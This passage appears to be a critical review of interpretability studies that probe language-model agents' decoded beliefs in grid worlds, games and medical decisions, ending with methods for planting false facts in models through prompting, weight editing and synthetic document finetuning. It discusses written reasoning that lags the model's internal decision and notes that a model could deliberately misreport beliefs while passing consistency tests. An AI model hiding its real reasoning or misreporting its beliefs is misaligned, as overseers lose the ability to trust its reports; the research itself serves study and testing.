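A nonlinear probe did best on 11-by-11 boards, where its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe, according to the paper's text. (The paper's chart shows 74.7% and 31.6% for those boards, and 39.1% for the linear probe on 15-by-15 boards.) Arghal and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the model encodes the board nonlinearly. But a linear probe could hardly have succeeded in this design, because it adds a contribution from the activations to a contribution from the coordinates. Moving one square to the right therefore changes its scores by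 the same amount on every board, so it can only divide a board into a few regions with straight edges. It couldn't reproduce scattered walls even if the activations contained a perfect linear record of each one. Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

The nonlinear probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret because Arghal and colleagues don't report how the probe performs on random labels or on an untrained network. The example boards in their prompts have a wall around the outside. On an 11-by-11 board, such a wall takes up 40 of the 121 squares, and a probe could classify all 40 correctly from their coordinates alone.

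The map was least precise about the agent and the goal. On 15-by-15 boards, the probe marked the goal's true square 87% of the time, but only 7% of the squares it marked as the goal were correct, which works out to about 12 marked squares per board. The single most probable square was the goal's true square on 80% of the smallest boards and 20% of the largest, though it was usually within a step or two.

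### Whether wrong moves fit the map

If the agent wants to reach the goal, an observer could explain a wrong move by supposing that the agent believed in a map on which that move would have been right. Arghal and colleagues tested whether the decoded map was such a map. They placed the agent and the goal on their most probable squares, worked out the best moves on the decoded map, and compared them with the move the agent made.

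| Board size | Moves right on the real board | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column averages 57.9% when every board size has equal weight, although the agent made mistakes about eight times as often on the largest boards as on the smallest. Averaging over wall densities instead gives 61.1%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the agent's failures come from inaccurate or fuzzy representations of the board rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. That conclusion depends on how often a wrong map would fit a wrong move by chance.

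Suppose the goal is straight up from the agent on an open board, and the probe places it one column to the left. UP is the only best move on the real board, but LEFT is also a best move on the decoded map. An agent that chose among the three wrong moves at random would go left a third of the time, and its mistake would seem to come from a false belief. If the decoded map has two best moves and both are wrong on the real board, a random mistake would fit the map at least two-thirds of the time. If the same moves are best on both, no mistake can fit. The chance rate therefore depends on how often the best moves differed between the real board and the decoded map at the steps where the agent went wrong, which Arghal and colleagues don't report.

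The agent's real mistakes may fit the decoded maps by accident more often than random mistakes would. On all but the smallest boards, the probe missed about 30% of the walls, so the maps contained shortcuts that didn't exist. An agent that headed toward the goal without checking for walls would make mistakes that looked right on such a map, whatever it represented about the walls.

The share of wrong moves that fit the decoded map also varied with wall density, from 88.4% on boards with few walls to 37.4% on the most maze-like ones. Misperception may cause most mistakes on open boards. But wrong moves are also more likely to fit the map by chance there, because an open board often has two best moves, while a maze without loops has only one.

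In an appendix, Arghal and colleagues report the reverse figure, the share of moves wrong on the decoded map that were right on the real board. It was 86.6% on the smallest boards and 61.1% on the largest. Although this isn't a chance rate, together with the table it implies that on 7-by-7 boards about 8.6% of all moves were right only on the real board and 1.3% were right only on the decoded map. On 15-by-15 boards both shares were about 13%. So when the two maps disagreed about a move on a small board, the real board predicted the agent's move much better. The agent must have been using information about those boards that the probe missed.

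Researchers could estimate the chance rate by replacing each mistake with a randomly chosen wrong move and counting how often these moves fit the decoded map. The observed 57.9% would be good evidence that the agent was acting on something like the decoded map if random wrong moves fit 20% of the time, but weak evidence if they fit 50% of the time.

In a conference poster, Arghal and colleagues allowed for the blur by considering up to ten candidate squares for the agent and the goal. This increased the share of the agent's moves that the decoded maps explained. But each additional candidate can add another move that counts as right, so that share would tend to rise even for an agent that moved at random.

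### The useless key

A false map of the walls wouldn't explain why the agent sometimes collected a key that opened nothing. Arghal and colleagues also tested the agent's attraction to the key on boards with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of these runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of them, compared with 75.5% on the same boards without a key.

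The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with goals because collecting keys is common in games. The agent may also have gone to the key because it falsely believed it would need it, since the prompt explained how keys open doors even on boards with no door. The map probes had no category for doors, so they couldn't have detected this belief. On their own, the behavioral results show that the key influenced the agent, but not whether it changed what the agent wanted or what it thought the task required.

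### How reasoning changed the map

Arghal and colleagues decoded the map again from the last tokens before the model gave its action. Accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. The probe identified the agent's true position 85% of the time before reasoning and 55% after, and the goal's position 83% of the time before and 56% after. It identified 68% of the walls both times.

A different probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 40.3% of the time using the model's representations from before reasoning, and 53.9% using those from after. But the share of cases in which it got all of the first four moves right fell from 13% to 9%. Random guessing would get all four right 0.4% of the time, though a probe could beat that just by learning that agents often move in the same direction several times in a row. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning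 shifts the model's representations away from the overall layout and toward the next move.

The fall in accuracy doesn't show that the agent had lost track of the board, which was still in the model's input. The network could retrieve information from it without copying that information to the last three tokens. The probe for moves got nearly half of the first moves wrong, even though, as Arghal and colleagues note, the model is almost certain of its move by the end of its reasoning. That probe missed information the model was about to use, and the map probe may have too.

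### Replacing the activations

Arghal and colleagues used patching to look for the activations that control the agent's move. They made pairs of 7-by-7 boards that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no correct move in common. They kept only the pairs where the agent chose a correct move on both boards. They then replaced activations from one run with those from the other, either for the whole board, for only the squares that had changed, or for the last tokens before or after reasoning.

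Replacing activations at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but replacing them at all layers always did. In a control where both boards called for the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 runs, so replacing activations didn't simply disrupt the model.

The researchers infer that the information behind the agent's choice is spread across layers. This is plausible, but replacing a board's activations at every layer is almost the same as giving the model the other board, so the replacement was likely to work whichever representation the model uses. The single-layer edits may have failed because the model had already copied the relevant information to tokens that the edits didn't change.

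None of these edits tested whether the agent uses the decoded map. A test like the one on Othello-GPT would move the decoded goal from one side of the agent to the other and check whether the agent turned around.

### Dividing regret into two parts

Checking whether a move is right on a decoded map ignores uncertainty and how serious a mistake would be. Okcu and colleagues accounted for both by treating the decoded belief as a set of probabilities and estimating a value for every state the agent could reach. They ran the agent 200 times, for a total of 3,194 decisions, on one 9-by-9 board where it had to collect a key and open a door to reach the goal. The board allowed 142 states, each defined by the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open.

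Let q(s) be the probability that the decoded belief gives to state s, and let V(s, a) be the value of where the agent ends up if it takes action a in that state. The expected value of an action under the belief is

E[V(a)] = Σ q(s) V(s, a)

The belief-action gap R is the expected value the agent gives up by taking its actual action, a*, instead of the best one under its own belief:

R = max E[V(a)] − E[V(a*)]

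The value of perfect information, I, is how much more the agent could expect to gain if it learned the true state before choosing:

I = E[max V(a)] − max E[V(a)]

In both formulas, the maximum is over the available actions. R and I add up to the total expected regret, which is how much worse the agent's action is, on average, than the best action for each state it might be in.

For example, suppose the decoded belief assigns probability 0.6 to state A and 0.4 to state B, and the agent goes left.

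| Move | Value in state A | Value in state B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Left | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Going right is the best choice under this belief, even though it isn't the best move in either state. By going left, the agent gives up R = 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If it knew the state, it could always choose a move worth 1, so I = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The total regret is R + I = 0.6. If the agent had gone right, R would have been zero and the total regret 0.3, all of it due to uncertainty.

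This calculation depends on the decoded belief being accurate. If the agent actually gave state B a probability of 0.8, then left was its best move, with an expected value of 0.8, and there was no gap. The researcher would have mistaken an error in the probe for an agent failing to act on its beliefs.

### The gap before and after reasoning

Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made after reasoning with the moves it made when they forced it to answer immediately.

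| Average over all 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Higher entropy means the probabilities are more spread out, so the decoded beliefs became vaguer. In states held out of the probes' training, the position probe identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Its top prediction was within one step of the true position 95.5% of the time before and 60.8% after. Accuracy on whether the agent had the key fell from 100% to 89.5%.

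Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make an agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. But a vaguer decoded belief can reduce R by itself. Spreading out the probabilities usually brings the expected values of different moves closer together, which makes any choice look less inconsistent. In the example above, going left would have given an R of 0.8 with a belief of 0.9 and 0.1, but gives an R of 0.2 with a belief of 0.5 and 0.5.

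R also fell from 0.514 to 0.288 on the 2,465 decisions where every probe decoded the state correctly, and from 0.316 to 0.199 on 762 decisions in states kept out of the probes' training. But the decoded beliefs again became vaguer in both groups. To separate the two effects, researchers could blur the beliefs decoded before reasoning until they were as vague as those decoded after it, then measure how much of the fall in R remained.

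### Where the values came from

The values are measured less well than the beliefs. Okcu and colleagues inferred the values from the agent's moves with a form of inverse planning. They averaged the model's activations in each state and treated the state's value as a weighted sum of those averages. They assumed that the probability of a move was proportional to exp(V), where V is the value of the state it leads to, and chose the weights that made the agent's actual moves as likely as possible.

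On new states, the fitted model predicted only 45.2% of the moves the agent chose after reasoning and 29.2% of those it chose before. Guessing at random among four moves would get 25%. When the researchers interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose, its preferred move was on a shortest route 76.7% of the time. So even allowing for ties between routes, the much simpler assumption that the agent wanted to take the shortest route would probably have predicted more of its moves than the fitted model did.

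A poor value model can create an apparent gap between an agent's beliefs and its behavior. If the agent moves toward the door and the model wrongly assigns a higher value to the square behind the agent, R counts the move as inconsistent with the agent's beliefs. But the move may have been sensible given those beliefs and the agent's real preferences.

Inferring the agent's values from the same moves they are used to judge can have the opposite effect. If the agent often bumps into a wall from a certain square, it stays on that square each time, so the fit would tend to give the square a high value, and the bumps would then count as good choices. Keeping some states out of the probes' training, as the researchers did for one of their comparisons, guards against overfitted beliefs but doesn't remove this circularity. A stronger design would infer the agent's values on one set of boards and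 use them to judge its moves on another.

Okcu and colleagues also fitted one value model to the moves from before reasoning and another to the moves from after it. A difference of 0.1 in value may not mean the same thing in both models, so the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may reflect a change of scale as well as a change in the moves. The researchers found the same pattern when they varied β, the setting for how reliably the agent picks the best option, but that doesn't put the two models on a common scale. It would help to know R for randomly chosen moves, both before and after reasoning.

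In a control experiment on four-room boards, Okcu and colleagues trained the value model on the best possible moves instead of the agent's moves, and its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore contain enough information to work out good moves, and the researchers take this as evidence that the agent doesn't fully use what it represents. However, the best moves follow a consistent rule, while some of the agent's mistakes may be close to random, and no value model can predict those well.

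### The three collisions

Most of these problems don't affect the three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall, because those decisions don't depend on estimated values. For each one, Okcu and colleagues gave the model the same board and varying amounts of its original reasoning, without revealing its final move. The model recognized that the direction it had chosen was blocked. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) describes similar mismatches between beliefs and actions in games.

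The researchers chose these cases because they were failures, so the cases can't show how common such collisions are. The model could still usually identify walls when asked. In a set of 33 states where the agent had gone wrong, it correctly answered 93.9% of questions about whether a neighboring square was a wall. When the researchers asked each question ten times and took the most common answer, accuracy was 97.0%.

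A comparison on 15 other decisions raises doubts about the probes. When asked which neighboring squares were walls, the model was always correct. Probes on activations from before the model reasoned were always right about the square above the agent, but right about the square to its left only 73.3% of the time. An observer who relied on the probes would have concluded that the agent misperceived some walls that it identified correctly when asked.

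This bears on the decoded maps that Arghal and colleagues used, even though they trained a different probe on different boards. Some walls missing from those maps may have been missing only from the probe's output, in which case a mistake that fits the map isn't evidence of misperception. However, the model may have worked out the answers only because someone asked, so Okcu and colleagues left them out of their calculation of the gap.

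### When the agent settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues next looked at how the model's choice of move developed as it reasoned. For 1,276 decisions, they cut off the reasoning at up to 80 points and measured how likely the model was to choose each move if it had to answer immediately. They defined the commitment point as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changed.

The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. Before that point, the agent changed its preferred move six times on average. For 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify a sentence where the agent settled on the final move in writing. The preference had stabilized before that sentence in all but one case, by a median of 523 tokens. Boppana and colleagues similarly found that a model's activations can reveal its answer before its written reasoning does.

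The decision wasn't necessarily hidden, though. In 63% of decisions, the text had already mentioned a possible move by the commitment point. The definition of settling in the text was also strict, requiring a concluding sentence with no later mention of a different move. And the commitment point can't be identified while the model is still reasoning, because it depends on what happens afterward. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preference still changed at least once more 8.9% of the time.

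If changes of mind came from corrected beliefs, the model's answers about the board should have changed at the same moments. The researchers checked this for a smaller group of decisions. After each sentence of reasoning, they asked the model six questions about the four neighboring squares, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). Of 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, 66 happened while all six answers stayed correct.

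These results suggest that the agent rarely changes its plan because it has noticed a mistake about its immediate surroundings. But its plans may also depend on walls farther away or on the route it has worked out, which the questions didn't cover. For example, the agent could switch from RIGHT to UP after realizing that the corridor on the right is a dead end, and all six answers would stay the same.

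The answers were still somewhat useful for predicting mistakes. The researchers tried to predict whether the model would switch from a good move to a bad one within the next three sentences. On their measure, random guessing scores 0.066 and perfect prediction scores 1. A predictor based on progress through the reasoning and the model's current preferences scored 0.273, and adding the answers about the board raised this to 0.334.

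### Editing the text and editing the activations

To find out what controls the final move, Okcu and colleagues gave the model the prompt from one decision followed by the written reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. On average, the model gave a probability of 60–67% to the move that matched that reasoning and 13–17% to the move it had originally made for the prompt. Telling the model to ignore the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

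The researchers could change the model's move by inserting one sentence in which it appeared to double-check the board and conclude that its second choice was correct. The model always switched to that choice if the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7 at that point. If the probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time. A similar sentence that named no move changed the model's preference in only 9.6% of cases.

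Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, where a probe could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Steering toward a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another run worked better, but produced the intended move in only 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

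The activations still matter despite this result, because the network can use the text only by computing activations. An inserted sentence names the move outright and influences every layer. The activation edits changed only one layer at a few tokens and left in place the rest of the reasoning, which still supported the original move. Okcu and colleagues also had no steering direction known to work on this model, so they couldn't check whether their method could change its moves.

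Neither set of edits targeted a belief about the board. The inserted sentence was about which move was correct, and the model could accept it without changing its beliefs about the walls. The probe at the edited tokens measured how decided the model was, not what it believed. To test whether the agent uses its beliefs about walls, researchers could insert "the square to my right is a wall" into the reasoning, or steer the activations until a probe decodes a wall there, and check whether the agent stops going right.

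## Stated, decoded and acted-on beliefs in games and reasoning tasks

In the grid world, GPT-OSS-20B received the whole board at every step, so its mistakes about walls concerned information it had. Many tasks require an agent to form beliefs about things it can't observe, such as another player's cards. Sobotka and colleagues used games with hidden information to compare what language models state, what probes decode from their activations, and how the models play. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B.

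### Three games with hidden information

The simplest was a matrix game, in which two players choose A or B at the same time and a payoff table determines how many points each gets. The opponent chose A with a fixed probability that the model had to infer from earlier rounds. The second was an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, a simplified poker from game theory. Three players each received one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The third was The Chameleon, a party game in which everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which of 16 words is secret. The four players each give a one-word clue, then vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping detection or by guessing the word.

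The researchers recorded activations at the last token before the model chose its move and trained linear probes on them to predict the hidden facts. They also asked the model directly, for instance which card it thought an opponent held. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers about the opponent's strategy in the matrix game, the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating), an opponent's poker card, and the identity of the chameleon, but not about the secret word.

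The secret words have no natural order and differ between categories, so a standard linear probe wasn't suitable. Sobotka and colleagues instead measured how closely the activations aligned with the model's internal representation of each of the 16 words. They attribute the exception to this cruder method.

The other four results could instead be due to differences in training and prompting. Those probes had trained on hundreds or thousands of games labeled with the true answers, while the model had no such examples and was prompted to reply with only the answer. Asking the model directly worked better than the readout in the one comparison where the readout had not been trained on true answers.

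When the input doesn't state a fact directly, a probe can still learn to infer it from evidence better than the model does. If the activations record how often the opponent chose A, a probe can estimate the opponent's strategy even if the model never inferred it. Sobotka and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing and with always giving the most common or average answer, which are less demanding baselines than predicting the fact from the input alone.

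Another experiment gives better evidence that the models did some of the inference. The prompt described two types of opponent, each with its own probability of choosing A, and the model had to work out which type it was facing. With the larger models, probes identified the type more than 75% of the time. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it couldn't have compared the opponent's moves with the two strategies by itself if those strategies varied from game to game. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had separate strategies for red and blue rounds. When the model had to derive each type's strategy from its payoffs, accuracy was sometimes close to chance.

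### Changing a belief as evidence arrives

In one prompt, the first type of opponent chose A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. A player who is undecided between them and then sees the opponent choose A should multiply the odds on the first type by 0.28/0.63, or 0.44. This lowers the probability of the first type from 50% to 31%. In general, if b(1) and b(2) are the probabilities of the two types and π(a) is each type's probability of making the observed move a, Bayes' rule requires

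change in log [b(1) / b(2)] = log [π₁(a) / π₂(a)]

Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between the changes in a model's beliefs and the changes this rule requires. For decoded beliefs, the correlation fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the matrix games and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon. In the matrix games with Llama, early changes were about the right size and later ones were too small. In the example above, a model that made only half the required change would lower the probability to 40% instead of 31%.

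Probe errors could explain some of this drift, because each change is the difference between two probe estimates. But the correlation also fell for stated beliefs, which don't depend on a trained probe. Stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely than decoded ones in the early rounds.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme failure to update in agents that carry out household tasks in a text simulation. An agent might read that there is a knife on the countertop and keep searching for one. The researchers examined 100 cases in which an agent had ignored such an observation. The agents typically formed a strong false belief after acting but before reading the result, and reading the result barely weakened that belief.

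The paper's "probes" of the agents' beliefs are yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" The researchers added a question to the record of the task and compared how strongly the model favored "yes" and "no" as its next word. They then subtracted the preference it had when it received the question without the record. The paper therefore measures stated beliefs, and its results don't show what a probe on the activations would have decoded. Sobotka and colleagues also call their direct questions "verbal probes".

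When Wang and colleagues added a description of the true situation to the record, the agents began answering correctly and completed more of the tasks. So the agents could often act sensibly once they had the right belief, at least when it was written out for them.

### From a belief to a move

A player's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what it believes about the opponent. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to the model's decoded belief in 1,000 matrix games. When the best response was A, which the prompt listed first, the model often chose it with a probability above 0.9. When the best response was B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. The researchers don't report how often the model chose the best response overall, but the difference between A and B shows that the order of the options had a large effect.

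Some of these failures may have little to do with beliefs. In the paper's example prompt, B has a higher payoff than A whatever the opponent does, so a player can choose B without knowing anything about the opponent. If payoffs are drawn independently at random, half of all games have an action that is better regardless of the opponent's choice. A model that picks the wrong action in such a game has failed to compare the payoffs, or prefers the first option. To test whether a model uses its belief about the opponent, researchers would need games in which the best response depends on that belief.

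The researchers also steered the models by adding the probes' weights to the models' activations. For example, they steered a model to represent an opponent's card as higher, then compared its play with a target, which was how it played when the opponent really had such a card. In the matrix games, steering brought the model's play closer to the target in about 70% of trials. For GPT-OSS-20B in poker, it did so in about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

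Sobotka and colleagues conclude that internal beliefs only weakly influence actions. Ineffective steering could also explain their result, since the experiment by Zhu and colleagues on characters' beliefs showed that a direction that decodes a belief well can be useless for changing behavior.

Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' play considerably, though it should have made little difference if they were already acting on that belief. With the belief in the prompt, the models were more likely to choose the best response when that was the second option, but they didn't consistently earn more points. Okcu and colleagues likewise found that text changed their agent's moves more easily than edits to its activations did.

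A model can also fail to act on knowledge in its own written reasoning. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this "knowing-doing gap" in Gemma2 27B, a Google model from 2024. The model had 50 turns to press buttons with different average rewards. The researchers asked it to write out a standard algorithm and then act on the scores it produced. The algorithm scores each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus for buttons the player has rarely tried.

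The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even then, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58% of the time, or 64% according to the paper's introduction) more often than the button with the highest score (21%). When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the algorithm, so its main difficulty was trying new buttons. An observer could describe its choices as a failure to use what it knew or as a preference for familiar rewards. Training smaller versions of the model with reinforcement learning made them explore more, and Schmied and colleagues report that it narrowed the gap between what the models calculated and what they did.

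### Whether a stated probability explains decisions

Without knowing an agent's goals, it is hard to tell whether it acts on its beliefs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests of stated beliefs that don't require this knowledge. They gave a model information about a patient and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain disease. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same information and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer the decision.

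The first condition is that the stated probability is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it captures everything the model knows about the disease that affects its decision. Suppose the model states a probability of 30% for each of 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, and 20 of those 40 are ill, compared with only 10 of the other 60. The model's decisions distinguish ill patients from healthy ones better than its stated probabilities do. If 30% had been its real belief about every patient, the share of ill patients should have been about the same in both groups.

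The second condition is that the stated probability must guide action. As it rises, the model should shift toward actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. Write q_a(p) for the probability of action a when the stated probability is p, and d_a for how much more that action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Then for any two stated probabilities p < p′,

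Σ q_a(p) d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) d_a

The researchers search for any values d_a, not all equal, that make the inequality hold. The model fails only if no such values exist.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both conditions exactly when its behavior could have come from a roughly rational agent that believed the stated probabilities. "Roughly rational" covers agents that choose somewhat randomly or tend to stick to a default. Meeting both conditions doesn't prove that a model has those beliefs, and a sufficiently sophisticated model could meet them while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

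The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure how large the failures were, the researchers predicted whether each patient was ill, first from the model's stated probability alone and then from that probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout. The stronger models' decisions therefore added fairly little information beyond their stated probabilities.

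On the second condition, nine combinations shifted clearly in the expected direction, and six were consistent with the condition but showed no clear shift. Only Llama-4 Scout on children with fever violated it.

A model can fail the first test without hiding anything. If it rounds its probabilities, it might state 30% for two patients when its beliefs are closer to 26% and 34%, and its decisions could reflect the difference. It could also fail because its preferences depend on the patient. For example, a model might underestimate the risk to older patients but be quicker to diagnose them because it thinks a missed diagnosis would harm them more. Its decisions would then carry information about illness that its honest probabilities lacked. Yamin and colleagues treat such information as part of the belief, because preferences that could depend on every detail of a case could explain any behavior.

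These tests work on models whose activations outsiders can't access. They would also work on probabilities decoded by a probe, which would help check the claim that decoded beliefs are better than stated ones. If the decoded probability satisfied both conditions and the stated one didn't, the decoded one would better account for the model's decisions, even if the stated one were closer to the truth.

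### Strengthening the rejected answer

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for competing beliefs inside a model while it reasoned. They gave Llama-3.3 70B and Gemma-3 27B factual questions, each with a false answer, such as "George Auriol worked in London. Where did George Auriol work?" The true answer is Paris. They took activations from the model's reasoning and inserted them in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model's continuation mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present in those activations. They defined an answer's dominance as the share of activations in which it was present.

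They subtracted the dominance of the false answer from that of the true one. For Gemma, the median difference was 0.45 when the prompt contained no false answer, −0.35 when it asserted one, and 0.34 when it only mentioned one in another context, as in "Ankara is a city". For Llama, the figures were 0.61, 0.21 and 0.49, in the same order. Asserting the false answer therefore lowered the difference much more than mentioning it did.

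To test whether the model's activations influence its choice of answer, the researchers found activations that contained only the answer the model had rejected. They reran the reasoning and added these activations at regular intervals, stopping before the final answer. This shifted the model's preference toward the rejected answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer they strengthened. A random change would shift it that way half the time. They counted any shift as a success, so the figures don't show how often the final answer changed.

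This is evidence that the activations influence the answer, but not necessarily that they encode a belief. Adding a representation of London could make the model more likely to write "London" without making it represent the claim that Auriol worked there. The control with a neutral mention doesn't rule this out, because it tested the measure of dominance, not the intervention. A better test would be to ask a question whose answer depends on the belief but isn't "London", such as which river runs through the city where Auriol worked.

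The models could also report their own dominance scores to some extent. After 30 examples with unexplained labels for low, medium and high dominance, they labeled new questions with 34–54% accuracy, against 33% for guessing. Adding activations for the false answer while Gemma processed factual questions, without changing the text, raised the share of questions it labeled "high" for that answer from 17% to 47%. A model's statements about itself can therefore depend on its internal state, though these reports were too inaccurate to rely on.

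### When a model settles on an answer

Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. They compared their probes with a second model that read the written reasoning. They also collected forced answers by cutting off the reasoning and making the tested model choose immediately.

The probe's labels were the model's own final answers, so they match what the model answered even when it was wrong. But the probe predicts the model's eventual answer, and the model may already be likely to give an answer it does not yet believe. The forced answers help because they show what the model would choose if it had to stop.

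A linear probe on a single token's activations was right only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe that could combine activations from all the tokens so far was right 88% of the time, averaged over every point in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly calls for recall. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. Random labels contain nothing that could help a probe predict answers to new questions, so this result was inevitable and doesn't show how much computation the probe did itself. The probe's performance on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is more informative. It predicted 68% of DeepSeek-R1's answers there without any further training.

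On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were usually correct from the start of the reasoning, while the reader needed much more of the text. The table shows the difference in how quickly the methods' accuracy improved as the reasoning went on. A value near zero means they improved at about the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
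|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The written reasoning kept pace only on the science questions, and less closely for GPT-OSS 120B than for DeepSeek-R1. The reader had instructions to reply "N/A" unless the text clearly leaned toward an answer, which caused some of its delay.

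When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Throughout, the probe assigned a probability above 90% to the answer the model eventually gave. On a question about Python, the probe at first assigned the highest probability to an answer that fit an older version of the language. Its top answer changed at about the point where the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

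Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning "performative", but they don't mean that it is intended to deceive. Training rewards a model for reaching the right answer, which does little to encourage stating the answer early.

DeepSeek-R1's expressions of doubt partly reflected real uncertainty. In 215 of its 522 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. Those responses contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realizations and corrections per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. But these moments didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't conclude from a "wait" in the text that the model is changing its mind at that point.

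Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made three other models answer after every sentence of reasoning. A model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. Depending on the set of questions, the jump came on average 13–23% of the way through the reasoning for Google's gemma-4-26B and 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B. The second range includes the 49% that Okcu and colleagues found for the same model in a grid world.

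Scalena and colleagues conclude that model choice matters more than task difficulty, which partly contradicts Boppana and colleagues. The disagreement may arise because Scalena and colleagues excluded every response where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Boppana and colleagues would expect the most performative reasoning in those cases.

They also tested whether the text after the jump still mattered by changing numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump and removed the later text, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump. The researchers describe the later reasoning as having little or no effect on the answer. But changing half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so enough errors in the later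 text can still change the answer after the model has settled on one.

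## Tests on models given a false belief on purpose

Researchers can avoid the label problem by giving an agent a false map. They can also train a model to hold a false belief, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, and then compare both the model's behavior and a probe's output with that belief.

As with the map, the model may not adopt the false belief it is given, and most of the evidence that it did comes from its behavior and from probes, the two methods researchers want to compare. When the two disagree, one of them may be misleading, or the model may have only partly adopted the belief.

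### Three ways to plant a fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Nine were egregious, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. Five were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. Five were false versions of events from before the model's training data ended, such as Kansas voters approving an anti-abortion amendment that they rejected in 2022. The last five concerned later events, so the model had never learned what really happened.

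The simplest method is to state the false claim in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. Prompting does not change the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the model keeps everything it learned about the real fact.

Direct editing changes a small part of the weights. The researchers used AlphaEdit, which finds a layer that links a subject to an attribute, such as cake baking to 350°F, and alters it so that the subject leads to a new attribute. This suits facts that fit in a short sentence, but the planted facts came with several paragraphs of supporting detail, which the researchers had to break up into many separate edits.

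Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model further on documents written as if the fact were true. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. The finetuned model learned to predict this text, much as it had in its original training. It wasn't trained to answer users' questions about the fact, so its later answers and actions depended on generalizing from the documents.

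### Distant tasks and direct challenges

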